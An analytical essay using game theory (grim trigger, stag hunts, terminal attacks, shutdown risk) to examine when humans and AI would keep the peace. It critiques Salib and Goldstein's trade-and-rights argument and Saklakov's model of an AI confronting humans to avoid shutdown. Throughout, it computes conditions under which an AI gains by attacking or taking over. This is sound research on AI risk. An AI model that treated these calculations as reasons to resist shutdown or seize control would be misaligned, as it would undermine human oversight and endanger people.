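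Fudenberg and Maskin themselves later complained that the theory "does not make sharp predictions", which Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) quote as a standard criticism in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. The problem is worse when the players don't know each other. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) point out in *Learning in Repeated Games* that the large number of equilibria limits how far analysis can tell a player what to do against an arbitrary partner. Humans and a new kind of AI would be in this position, with no shared history to suggest which equilibrium to expect.

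### A known last round

Grim trigger also works only if the victim can retaliate in a later round. Suppose both sides know that round 100 will be the last. Neither side can punish an attack in that round, so both attack. Since they will attack in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, they gain nothing from restraint in round 99 and attack then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so both sides attack throughout.

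John Nash was apparently the first to point this out. According to *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), he did so in private correspondence that Merrill Flood quoted in his 1952 report on an informal session of 100 rounds.

The harm comes from knowing when the game will end. A game with a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round also lasts 100 rounds on average, but its discount factor is 0.99, well above both thresholds. A fixed date for retiring an AI would create a known last round, and so might a date after which both sides expected the AI to be strong enough to get its way whatever humans did. If such dates are unavoidable, keeping them uncertain could make peace easier to sustain, though an AI that feared retirement at any moment might become less patient.

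Backward induction unravels cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because a single round has only one equilibrium, mutual defection. In a stag hunt, both sides can cooperate in the last round if each expects the other to, so cooperation need not unravel. Economic integration deep enough to raise R above T would therefore also protect peace when both sides know which round is the last.

In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson explained how cooperation can be rational despite the backward induction argument, even in a prisoner's dilemma. They supposed that each player is slightly unsure about the other's payoffs or possible moves. If there is a small chance that the opponent is committed to some form of conditional cooperation, a self-interested player may gain by cooperating for most of the game.

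A version by Fudenberg and Maskin makes it possible to calculate how long peace could last. Suppose each side sees a 1 per cent chance that the other will play grim trigger regardless of its own interests. With n rounds left and no discounting, a self-interested side that attacks gets at most 5,000 now and 1,000 in each later round. If it plays grim trigger instead, it gets 3,000 in every round against a committed opponent. Against a self-interested one, the worst it can get is 0 now and 1,000 in each later round. Holding off is better if

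0.01 × 3,000n + 0.99 × 1,000(n − 1) ≥ 5,000 + 1,000(n − 1),

which is true when at least 250 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, there is then an equilibrium in which self-interested players keep the peace for at least the first 750. If the chance of a committed opponent is 10 per cent, peace need not break down until fewer than 25 rounds remain.

Humans are likely to be unsure of an AI's goals, so the doubt this argument requires is easy to imagine. But its effect depends on what they suspect the AI is committed to doing. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that varying the committed type's behavior can sustain any outcome the folk theorem allows, however small the chance of meeting that type. A suspicion that an AI might be committed to attacking would do nothing for peace. People in experiments also don't simply follow backward induction. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's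 Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) found that how much they cooperate at the start depends strongly on the payoffs and other terms of the game.

### Moves that are hard to observe

The results so far assume that each side knows exactly what the other did. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter examined a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a member has secretly produced too much, or only that demand is weak. If the members ignored low prices, cheating would be profitable. They therefore start a temporary price war whenever the price falls far enough, even though in equilibrium nobody has cheated.

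Humans and AI could face a similar problem. Humans may be unable to tell whether an AI has copied itself to an outside server, and the AI may not know whether engineers are preparing to retrain it. Suppose δ is 0.9 and every real attack is detected, but in 5 per cent of peaceful rounds a false alarm convinces both sides that an attack has happened. If they play grim trigger, the first false alarm leads to permanent war, and the average value of a round falls from 3,000 to about 2,380. If they fight for only two rounds after each alarm, the average is about 2,840, and the threat of war still deters a real attack.

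Missed attacks have a different effect. Suppose there are no false alarms, but a covert attack comes to light with probability d. Under grim trigger, the punishment is now only a risk, and the condition for peace becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + d(R − P)].

With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, the minimum discount factor that sustains cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.8 if players detect one attack in four, and to 0.91 if they detect only one in ten. A longer punishment can't make up for poor detection, because grim trigger already punishes forever and distant rounds count for little.

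Fudenberg and Maskin mention an earlier result by Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Maskin on games in which players see only outcomes that depend partly on chance. In these games, the payoffs players can reach in equilibrium may stay short of what complete patience would allow, however close δ comes to 1. Later theorems showed that sufficiently patient players can still reach most of those payoffs when the public evidence is informative enough to reveal who deviated.

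### When the victim cannot retaliate

A known ending and poor monitoring make peace harder to sustain, but the threat of retaliation still works in many cases. The threat fails more completely if the first attack can eliminate the victim, because under grim trigger the victim carries out the punishment. The calculations above don't apply in that case, since they require the same game to resume after every attack.

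Building a reputation also becomes harder, since a player must survive the early rounds to benefit from how it behaved in them. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games in which a player's actions can end play permanently. This possibility can prevent a long-lived player from establishing a reputation. Without strong assumptions about how exit happens, the theory again rules out few outcomes.

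Some folk theorems allow the game to change. They apply to stochastic games, in which play moves between states with different payoffs, and the players' moves affect which state comes next. For example, a war might leave both sides in a poorer state from which they could slowly recover. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved that patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in such games. But the theorem requires that the starting state not affect which long-run payoffs are available to the players, or the lowest long-run payoff to which opponents can hold each player.

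A conflict that can eliminate one side violates this requirement. It has at least three states: both sides can act, only humans can, or only the AI can. While both can act, the AI's payoff might average 3,000 per round. Once humans have disabled it for good, it gets 0 in every round, so a single move has permanently changed which payoffs are feasible.

The requirement is needed because the possibility of eliminating a rival changes the effect of patience. In an ordinary repeated game, the gain from an attack lasts one round, so it matters less as players put more weight on the future. If the attack removes a rival for good, the gain may last for the rest of the game. Greater patience then increases the value of victory as well as the value of peace, so the usual argument that enough patience makes peace possible no longer works.

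*The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) assumes that no single player can stop play from eventually moving between all the states, so the others can ensure that the present state has little effect on the distant future. This assumption clearly excludes conflicts in which one side can eliminate the other, because elimination stops play from returning to the states where both sides exist.

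Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, prove a result for a different setting, in which rounds become very short while the rate at which states change stays fixed. The state is then very unlikely to change in any one round. A slow campaign to weaken an opponent could fit this description, because the opponent would have many rounds to respond, but a sudden attack that succeeds in one round would not.

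Economists have studied the same problem in markets where firms can go bankrupt. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2017) models a market that bankrupt firms leave for good, and where a firm's chance of surviving a price war depends on its financial strength. Under some conditions, including that no new firms can enter, sufficiently patient firms start a price war at once in every equilibrium, and it lasts until at most one firm is left. Impatience can make collusion easier in this model, although it makes cooperation harder under grim trigger.

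Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015) consider two firms with financial constraints and find that the standard grim-trigger threat can fail because one firm may gain by ruining the other. Their modified folk theorem is limited to outputs at which neither firm can bankrupt its rival without going bankrupt itself. Humans and AI would be in a comparable position only if each could still destroy the other after being attacked, or if each depended on the other to survive.

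## When an attack ends the game

Even an attacker that faces no retaliation loses whatever its opponent would have gone on providing. If that loss is large enough, compromise can still be worth more than confrontation.

### The condition for compromise

Suppose that each round of peace is worth g to a side, and that attacking a peaceful opponent is worth T and ends the game. T now stands for everything the attacker will ever get from its victory, valued at the moment of the attack, so no further payoffs follow. Permanent peace is worth g/(1 − δ). Compromise is therefore worth at least as much as a terminal attack when

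g/(1 − δ) ≥ T, or equivalently δ ≥ 1 − g/T.

If g is 100 and T is 1,000, the minimum discount factor is 0.9. When δ is the chance of another round, the game must last at least T/g rounds on average, here ten, for peace to make up for the prize that a side forgoes by not attacking.

A side that keeps the peace today might still plan to attack later. If it waits one round, it gets g now and the prize a round late, which is worth g + δT. This is at least as much as T when g ≥ (1 − δ)T, which is the same condition as before. Nor does a longer wait change the answer. A side that keeps the peace for n rounds and then attacks gets

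(1 − δⁿ) × g/(1 − δ) + δⁿ × T.

This is a weighted average of the value of permanent peace and the value of attacking at once, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The table shows the value of each plan when g is 100 and T is 1,000.

| Discount factor (δ) | Attack now | Attack after one round | Attack after ten rounds | Never attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 900 | 554 | 500 |
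| 0.90 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,401 | 2,000 |

Each round of delay lowers the attacker's payoff at 0.8 and raises it at 0.95. The best plan is either to attack at once or never to attack.

That result holds only while g, T and δ stay the same. Suppose δ is 0.95 and an AI expects its prize to rise from 1,000 to 3,000 after ten rounds because it will be stronger. Ten peaceful rounds followed by an attack would be worth about 2,600, more than the 2,000 from permanent peace, so the AI would wait and then strike. Humans would get only about 800 from the ten peaceful rounds. If they foresaw the attack and could still win 1,000 by striking now, they would do better to strike first. On the forum where Salib and Goldstein announced their article, a reader raised a similar worry, that trade might only give an AI time to gather the resources for a takeover that was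 more likely to succeed.

When P is 0, the grim-trigger condition, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), becomes δ ≥ 1 − R/T, which has the same form as the new condition. The attacker's later payoffs are then zero in both cases, under grim trigger because its opponent punishes it that severely, and when an attack ends the game because T already includes everything the attacker will get.

A terminal attack is therefore hard to deter because of the size of the prize. If a single round of peace were worth 3,000 and a terminal attack were worth 5,000 in total, the minimum discount factor would be only 0.4, compared with 0.5 in the ordinary repeated game, where an attacker still receives 1,000 in every round of the war that follows. But an attacker that takes over everything its rival controls may gain hundreds or thousands of times as much as it would from one more round of peace.

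### Trade as the gain from peace

Salib and Goldstein expect the gain from peace to come from trade. An AI needs computing power to pursue its goals, and at present humans own the computers. The AI might offer to design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Each side would receive something it valued more than what it gave up.

Without enforceable contracts, an exchange between a buyer and a seller is a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's example, a seller gets 1 from keeping her goods. A buyer values them at 6, so a sale at a price of 3 would leave each with 3. But a buyer who already has the goods does better by not paying, and a seller who already has the money does better by not delivering.

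| Payoffs (buyer first, seller second) | Neither performs | Only the seller performs | Only the buyer performs | Both perform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No enforceable contract** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |
| **Enforceable contract** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

In the first row, cheating is the dominant strategy for both, so rational parties don't bargain. In the second row, the victim of a breach can sue. The court makes the offender pay damages, usually the agreed price, and litigation uses up some of the value. A party that breaches while the other performs now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by performing. Performing is now the dominant strategy, so each exchange gives both parties 3.

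The damages reduce the cheat's payoff from 5 to 2 and raise the victim's from 0 to 2. If the court punished cheats but gave nothing to their victims, the exchange would be a stag hunt, in which a party that expected to be cheated would still do better by cheating. Compensation removes this reason to cheat. Retaliation after an attack cannot do the same, because it hurts the attacker without restoring what the victim has lost.

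In *44*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Filan (2025) interviewed Salib about the article. Salib explained that a contract between humans and an AI not to attack each other would fail because a breach would leave nobody to enforce it: "If all the judges are dead, what court are you going to go to?" Courts can enforce a contract for vaccines or computing time because they still exist after a breach.

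### War and trade in one game

Salib and Goldstein next let each side choose between trading and the all-out attack of their original game. If both trade, each gets 3, and the payoffs from attacking are unchanged. If they played this game only once, both sides would attack, because an attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3 if the other side trades, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks.

Trade leaves both sides able to trade again, whereas an attack ends play. In the interview with Filan, Salib described humans and AI as waking up every day and deciding whether to go to war or write some small contracts. The payoff from peace is therefore the sum of all the trades:

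| Payoffs (humans first, AI second) | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans trade** | 0, 5,000 | Sum of all trades for each |

After 1,667 rounds, trade has given each side 5,001, slightly more than it could have gotten by attacking. Their combined wealth is then more than 10,000, compared with at most 6,000 without trade. Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade can overcome the prisoner's dilemma, and that its long-run value has no upper limit as long as the exchanges continue. Completing 1,667 rounds takes a little over four and a half years at one trade a day, or 32 years at one a week.

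The combined game makes peace look less valuable than the original game did. In the original, two sides that ignored each other got 3,000 each from using their own shares of the world's resources. Salib and Goldstein leave this option out of the combined game because, they argue, ignoring is never a rational move in a prisoner's dilemma. But two sides that trade would presumably still use their own resources. If they kept the 3,000 and added the gains from trade, the trades would need to be worth only 2,000 to match an attack, which would take 667 rounds. Correcting the omission would therefore strengthen the article's case for peace.

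### What discounting does to the result

The figure of 1,667 rounds assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they ignore discounting, and say that including it would in general just mean that cooperation needed more rounds to come out ahead. That is true only of very patient players. With discounting, n rounds of trade are worth

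3(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ),

which never exceeds 3/(1 − δ) however large n becomes. If this limit is 5,000 or less, no number of rounds can make trade worth more than an attack. The figures below are not in the article but follow from its payoffs.

| Discount factor (δ) | Average number of rounds if δ is the chance of another | Upper limit on the value of trade | Rounds needed for trade to be worth more than 5,000 |
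|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 300 | No number is enough |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3,000 | No number is enough |
| 0.9994 | 1,667 | 5,000 | No number is enough |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | 1,667 |

With g at 3 and T at 5,000, the condition derived above means that trade is worth at least as much as an attack only if δ ≥ 1 − 3/5,000 = 0.9994. A player with a discount factor of 0.999, which sounds very patient, would value an endless future of trade at 3,000 and would rather attack. At 0.9995, trade eventually overtakes an attack, as the footnote says, but it takes more than twice as many rounds as it would without discounting.

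When the future is uncertain, the relationship must be expected to last 1,667 rounds for peace to be worth as much as an attack. The possibility of trading 1,667 times is not enough, because a relationship with no fixed end may still have a high chance of ending soon.

The minimum discount factor in the ordinary repeated game was only 0.5, or an average of two rounds. The minimum is much higher here because each round of peace yields 3 in the combined game instead of 3,000, while the attacker's prize is still 5,000. If each trade were worth 30, the minimum would fall to 0.994, and if each were worth 300, to 0.94. Keeping the 3,000 from the original game as well as the gains from trade, as suggested above, lowers it only to 0.9985.

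The 0.9994 requirement is harder to meet when rounds last longer. If humans and the AI trade once a year, the chance that the relationship will end can be no more than 0.06 per cent a year. If they trade every day, the same factor compounds to about 0.80 over a year, so a side that cares a fifth less about next year than about this one would still keep the peace. Daily trades worth 3 add up to 1,095 a year, or 22 per cent of the prize for attacking. Trading more often helps only if it raises this yearly total, since splitting the same deal into smaller trades makes each one worth less.

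Salib and Goldstein describe their numbers as schematic, so 1,667 and 0.9994 are not forecasts. It is more useful to compare the yearly gain from trade with the value of everything an attacker could seize. If trade brought an AI 5 per cent of that value each year, the AI would need an annual discount factor of at least 0.95 for continued trade to be worth as much as an attack. This calculation treats the prize as a fixed sum. If the victor instead drew an income from what it had seized, a more patient AI would also value victory more.

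### What contracts add to the model

Because peace requires so much patience in this model, it is less clear what contracts contribute. Filan asked Salib whether reputation might serve the same purpose as contracts in small, repeated trades. He observed that going to court often costs more than a purchase is worth, and that customers can warn others about a company that cheats them.

The payoffs in the trade game support his doubt. Without contracts, they are those of the original prisoner's dilemma divided by 1,000, so grim trigger can again sustain honest trade at a discount factor of 0.5. Forgoing a terminal attack takes a discount factor of at least 0.9994, so two sides that patient would have ample reason to honour their trades even if no court could enforce them.

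Salib's answer goes beyond the two-player model. He agreed that reputation matters a lot in the present economy, but said it works best in small, close communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Complex economies also need commitments between strangers. An AI without legal rights can't be sure of keeping what it earns, because if its owner took the money in its digital wallet, the law would treat that money as having always been the owner's.

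In the condition for compromise, property rights make g positive for the AI, because trade is worth nothing to a party whose earnings can be confiscated. Contract law then increases g by letting the AI deal with many more people and make larger bargains. These are good reasons to think law would matter, but the combined game doesn't capture them, because it has only two players and assumes a gain of 3.

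### Whether an attacker keeps its past gains

Salib and Goldstein use a three-round game in an appendix to show formally that repeated trade can outweigh an attack. In each round, a side can cooperate, cheat on the current contract or end the game for good. If both cooperate, each gets 4. If both cheat, each gets 1. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets 3. If only one side ends the game, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both end it at once, each gets 2.

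Three rounds of cooperation are worth 12, which is more than 10. Salib and Goldstein work backwards from the last round and find an equilibrium in which both sides cooperate throughout. If one side cheats in the first round and both cooperate afterwards, the cheat gets 10 and the other side gets 11 under the payoffs as described. The appendix's summary table swaps these two numbers, but this doesn't affect the equilibrium.

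The result depends on the assumption that a side forfeits its earlier gains if it ends the game. Each side gains 8 over the first two rounds. If it cooperates again in the last round, it finishes with 12. If it ends the game instead, it finishes with 10 in total.

If attackers kept their past gains, a side that attacked in the last of three rounds would finish with 18 instead of 12 against an opponent that cooperated, and with 10 instead of 8 against one that attacked. Both sides would therefore attack in round three. Knowing this, a side in round two could get 14 by attacking first, compared with 10 if both cooperated once more and then fought. In round one, it could get 10 by attacking first instead of 6. Both sides would therefore attack in round one, and each would get 2. Adding rounds wouldn't help if both sides knew which was the last, because attacking a cooperative opponent in that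 round would still earn 10 instead of 4.

This is the usual problem of a known last round. Salib and Goldstein recognise it in another footnote, where they say that the peaceful equilibrium appears only if the game has no predetermined number of rounds. By that standard, a three-round game shouldn't have a peaceful equilibrium, and it has one only because attackers forfeit their past gains. If attackers keep those gains and the game has no fixed end, the appendix's payoffs allow peace when δ is at least 1 − 4/10, or 0.6.

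The main model makes the same assumption, because an attack at any point sets the attacker's total payoff at 5,000. A side that attacks after gaining 3,000 from 1,000 trades would finish with 5,000, when it should have 8,000. Oddly, the assumption also means that after 1,667 rounds a side would have no reason to attack even if it knew trade was about to stop for good, because attacking would reduce what it already had.

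If an attacker keeps its past gains from trade, only the value of future trade can deter an attack. In that case, a long history of profitable trade gives no protection once both sides know when trade will end, for example because the AI will no longer need anything humans can offer.

An attack could destroy some past gains, such as power stations and other assets that humans and AI had built with the proceeds of trade. But it couldn't undo a calculation that an AI had already run on rented computers, or the protection that people had already received from a vaccine. Any savings that survived the war would also add to the victor's prize. Suppose both sides save everything they gain from trade on top of an initial 3,000 each, and a one-sided attack still destroys a sixth of the total and gives the attacker the rest. After 1,000 rounds, each side has 6,000 and an attacker would finish with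 10,000, so the immediate gain from attacking has doubled from 2,000 to 4,000.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Salib and Goldstein first say that contract rights could make cooperation the dominant strategy. They later correct this and describe the combined game as a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. The combined game is a stag hunt only if peace is worth more than 5,000.

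Cooperation nonetheless has far greater payoffs in their model, and they argue that two standard criteria both point to peace as the single rational strategy. The first is payoff dominance, which favours an equilibrium that is better for every player. Peace meets this test if it is worth more than 1,000, the payoff from mutual attack.

Risk dominance, the second criterion, is harder to satisfy. The appendix describes permanent cooperation, with payoffs of 12 each, as the unique risk-dominant equilibrium. But against an opponent equally likely to cooperate or to end the game, cooperating gives 12 or 0 and ending the game gives 10 or 2. Both average 6, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. The tie depends on the numbers chosen. With a fourth round and the same forfeiture rule, cooperation would be worth 16 and would be risk-dominant.

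In the main model, trading gives the full value of peace against a peaceful opponent and 0 against an attacker, while attacking gives 5,000 and 1,000 respectively. Peace is therefore risk-dominant only if it is worth more than 6,000, which requires a discount factor above 0.9995. According to the article's summary of the combined game, peace is worth more than 5,000 to each side, which isn't enough to make it risk-dominant. If peace were worth 5,100, a side would do better to attack if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 9 per cent.

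Peace quickly becomes more secure as the players become more patient. At a discount factor of 0.9998, trade is worth 15,000, and a side should not attack unless it thinks the other is more than 91 per cent likely to attack immediately. Salib and Goldstein's optimism is reasonable for players this patient, although an ongoing risk of attack in later rounds would reduce the value of peace just as impatience does.

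Some models assume away the problem of choosing between equilibria. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, study states that can invest in a technology for eliminating their rival. They work out equilibrium behaviour for every discount factor, with both high and low costs of elimination. They assume that diplomacy never fails, so the states never play an equilibrium when another would be better for both. If humans and AI could rely on such diplomacy, suspicion would no longer matter. They would still have to be patient, but a discount factor just above 0.9994 would be enough for peace in the combined game.

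Salib and Goldstein accept that coordination becomes harder if the payoffs from peace and war are closer together, if the two sides are unsure of each other's payoffs, or if either doubts that the other is rational. Legal rights for AIs could help in these cases even if they left the payoffs unchanged. By granting them, humans would show that they valued long-run trade more than war, that they understood this, and that they intended to act on it. Repeated small contracts could build trust, just as regular inspections and exchanges of information support nuclear arms agreements.

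They also favour granting these rights before AI systems are powerful enough to attack. Humans would in effect move first, so an AI that later became dangerous would already have seen them choose peace. The choice would be more convincing than a promise because humans would probably give something up by making it. They could have forced a weak system to work only for them, but under a contract they would have to share the gains.

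A signal like this can help two sides reach a peaceful equilibrium only if one exists. With the article's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.999, an AI certain that humans would never attack would still prefer the 5,000 it gets from attacking them to the 3,000 it gets from trade. With a discount factor above 0.9994, the same certainty would give the AI a reason to hold off.

The strength of the signal also depends on how easily humans could take the rights back. In response to the worry that an early grant would be irreversible, Salib and Goldstein say that humans would probably unite to override the rights if AI systems did something very frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power. An AI could accept this if humans withdrew rights only from systems that had attacked them, since it could keep its rights by staying peaceful. But if one system's attack might lead humans to withdraw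 every system's rights, a peaceful AI would risk losing its trade because of another AI's actions.

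## Shutdown risk, patience and the chance of winning

In the games so far, an attacker gains what it takes from its victim. Winning also removes the risk that the victim will attack first. For an AI that humans can switch off at any time, this protection might be worth more than anything it could take.

### Confronting humans to escape shutdown

Saklakov's model isolates this motive. An AI earns a reward r in every round it runs. If it cooperates, humans shut it down permanently with a fixed probability h after each round, and it earns nothing from then on. If it confronts them, it takes a one-off loss K and earns no reward in that round, but then receives r in every later round with no risk of shutdown. Winning doesn't raise its reward per round, so its only reason to fight is to protect the reward it already gets.

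A cooperative AI receives the next round's reward only if it is still running, so its effective discount factor is δ(1 − h). Cooperating for as long as humans allow is worth

r/(1 − δ(1 − h)),

and confronting them at once is worth

δr/(1 − δ) − K.

With r = 1, δ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, cooperating is worth 50.25 to the AI and confronting humans is worth 99 − K, so confrontation is better for the AI if K, its loss from confrontation, is less than 48.75, or about 49 rounds of reward. Impatience lowers the value of both plans, but the risk of shutdown lowers only the value of cooperating. If h were zero, cooperating would be worth 100, and the AI would never confront humans.

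Suppose K is 20, so confronting is worth 79. The AI then cooperates only if the risk of shutdown is below about 0.27 per cent a round. If a round is a month, that is about 3 per cent a year. A commercial system that expects its owner to replace it after about two years faces a risk of roughly 4 per cent a month, far above the limit.

Saklakov derives two thresholds from these formulas (Lemmas 1 and 2 in the main text, but 2 and 3 in the introduction). One is a threshold for patience. For any positive h and finite K, the AI does better to confront if its discount factor is above a certain level, which is 1/(1 + √h) when K is zero. With a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, the threshold is 0.91 when K is zero and about 0.983 when K is 20.

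The other threshold is the highest cost that the AI would pay to confront humans. With r = 1, it is

K* = δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − h)).

The first three rows below use cases from the paper, and the last two apply the same formula to a more patient AI.

| Discount factor (δ) | Shutdown risk per round (h) | Value of cooperating | Value of confronting at no cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
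| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | Confronting never pays |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 1% | 91 | 999 | 908 |
| 0.999 | 0.01% | 909 | 999 | 90 |

In the last row, the AI would give up 90 rounds of reward to remove a shutdown risk of only one in 10,000 per round.

Saklakov also claims that almost every misaligned AI has a positive incentive to confront humans. The claim relies on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that most goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown in a broad class of environments. The thresholds show that this claim is too strong, because an AI may prefer to keep running but stand to lose too much by fighting for it. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, an AI would accept the risk rather than fight if K were 5.

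The model represents an aligned AI as having an enormous K, because its own values make it strongly averse to harming or disobeying humans, so it never confronts anyone. A limited aversion is less reliable. When the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent, an aversion worth 100 rounds of reward would restrain an AI with a discount factor of 0.99, but not one with a discount factor of 0.999. Training that makes one system safe could therefore fail in a more patient successor with the same aversion.

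### Whether peace is an equilibrium

Saklakov next lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. The outcome depends on the paper's "confrontation incentive", Δ, which is the value of confronting minus the value of cooperating. According to Theorem 2, a stable peaceful equilibrium can exist if Δ is negative, but not otherwise.

The proof is informal, but its main conclusion is right when Δ is positive. An AI that gains by attacking humans who trust it will do so, and humans who foresee the attack won't trust it. When Δ is exactly zero, the AI is indifferent between attacking and cooperating. Cooperating is then still a best reply, so mutual trust is an equilibrium, though a fragile one.

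Saklakov calls shutting the AI down first the humans' dominant strategy when Δ is zero or more. This conflicts with the paper's own payoffs, in which humans do better by trusting a cooperative AI than by shutting it down. They shut it down only because they expect it to attack, so they would have no reason to do so if they believed it had nothing to gain by attacking.

A positive Δ also does not always lead to mutual attack. The AI gets 0 if humans shut it down without a fight, and an unspecified "low" payoff if both sides attack. If this low payoff is above 0, the AI does better by fighting whatever humans do, and both sides attack. But if a war would damage the AI and it would lose anyway, its payoff from fighting could be below 0, and it would do better to submit if it expected a shutdown. Humans would rather trust an AI that was going to submit, but the AI would then rather attack them.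 The only equilibrium in this case has both sides randomising, so war is possible but not certain.

A negative Δ doesn't guarantee peace either. Saklakov calls the interaction an assurance game and accepts that humans may shut down an AI they suspect, even if it had no desire to fight. Peace therefore also requires that humans be able to see that Δ is negative. Saklakov doubts that they could, citing proofs that finding an optimal plan can be computationally intractable in complex environments, especially when the planner can't observe everything.

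Those proofs concern the hardest cases. Humans could calculate Δ with one line of arithmetic if they knew the model's four numbers, but they would have to know them very precisely. Saklakov treats an incentive as significant only if confronting is worth at least 5 per cent more than cooperating, partly to allow for measurement error. If humans believe that δ is 0.99, h is 0.01 and K is 48.75, they will conclude that the AI is indifferent between confronting and cooperating. But if δ is really 0.991, confronting is worth 16 per cent more.

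### When a takeover can fail

In the model, the AI always wins if it attacks. Suppose instead that its attack succeeds with probability v and that failure leaves it with nothing. With δ at 0.99, h at 0.01 and no payoff lost by attacking, an attack is worth 99v, so the AI does better not to attack if v is below about 0.51. If attacking also lowers its payoff by 20, whether it wins or loses, it needs at least a 0.71 chance of success.

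Failure could also be worse for the AI than nothing, for example if humans undid what it had already achieved. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper about rivals racing to build advanced AI, includes a formula for a nuclear first strike that allows for such a loss. If D is the loss from a failed strike and waiting is worth 0, striking pays only when the prize is greater than

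[K + (1 − v)D]/v.

In Saklakov's example, waiting is worth 50.25 to the AI. If a failed takeover lowered its payoff by another 50, the AI would need a 0.67 chance of success to prefer a takeover to waiting, even with K at zero. If failure lowered its payoff by 100, it would need a 0.76 chance.

The AI might also lose less from a shutdown than the model assumes. If every successor shared enough of its goals to give it 40 per cent of the reward it would have earned itself, cooperating would be worth about 70 instead of 50, and the most the AI would give up for certain victory would fall from 49 to 29.

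These changes make confrontation less attractive, but great patience can outweigh them. The next table gives the lowest chance of success at which an attack is worthwhile when the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent a round, K is zero and failure is worth nothing.

| Discount factor (δ) | Value of cooperating | Value of certain victory | Lowest chance of success at which attacking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
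| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | Attacking never pays |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | 99 | 0.51 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 999 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 9,999 | 0.01 |

An AI with a 1 per cent risk of shutdown each round can expect to run for about 100 rounds, so cooperating is never worth more than 100 to it. The value of victory has no such limit, so a very patient AI would accept a one in a hundred chance of winning.

This extreme result depends on the assumption that victory ends all danger forever. A victorious AI might still face hardware failures or rival systems. If these gave it a 0.1 per cent chance of losing everything each round, victory could be worth at most about 1,000, and even the most patient AI would need at least a one-in-ten chance of success.

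### Two opposite effects of patience

In an ordinary repeated game, patience supports peace because it gives more weight to later punishment. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) shows that patience can also encourage war. In its model, which has no shutdown risk, two sides divide a prize in every round, and each must keep spending on arms to protect its share. A war destroys part of one round's prize and eliminates the loser. The winner then takes the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms.

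In any single round, both sides would prefer some agreed division to a war that affected only that round. But staying armed uses resources in every round, and a victory would save them. The more future rounds count, the larger this saving becomes, so above a critical discount factor both sides prefer to fight.

McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The prize was 100 points a round, each player spent 30 a round on arms, and a conflict destroyed 30 of those 100 points. Players who settled kept 20 each per round. If either player chose conflict, the computer picked a winner at random, who got 40 in the first round and 100 in every later one. With these numbers, conflict is the better choice if the chance of another round is above one third.

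The students chose conflict 27 per cent of the time when there was no second round, 63 per cent when the chance of another round was 0.5, and 66 per cent when it was 0.75. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant. Each student made a single choice per match, which fixed the outcome of all later rounds. A player whose opponent chose conflict could expect the same payoff from either choice, so the experiment shows how people weigh a costly fight against later gains when fear of a surprise attack is not a factor.

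A single condition can show when patience has each effect. It combines the terminal attack from the trade-based model with Saklakov's risk of shutdown and a chance that the attack fails. None of those works states it, so it is a synthesis. A side prefers compromise if

g/(1 − δ(1 − h)) ≥ vw/(1 − δ) − K.

The value of compromise is on the left, where g is what the side gains from each peaceful round and h is the chance per round that the other side attacks it or shuts it down. The value of attacking is on the right, where v is the chance of success, w is the income per round after victory, and K is the cost of the attack, whether or not it succeeds. Failure is worth nothing. For simplicity, income from victory starts at once, whereas in Saklakov's model it starts a round later.

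The table compares a secure peace with one that has a 1 per cent chance of ending in each round, using g = 0.6, v = 0.5, w = 1 and K = 20.

| Discount factor (δ) | Value of compromise if h is 0 | Value of compromise if h is 1% | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 5.5 | −15 |
| 0.99 | 60 | 30.15 | 30 |
| 0.999 | 600 | 55 | 480 |
| 0.9999 | 6,000 | 59 | 4,980 |

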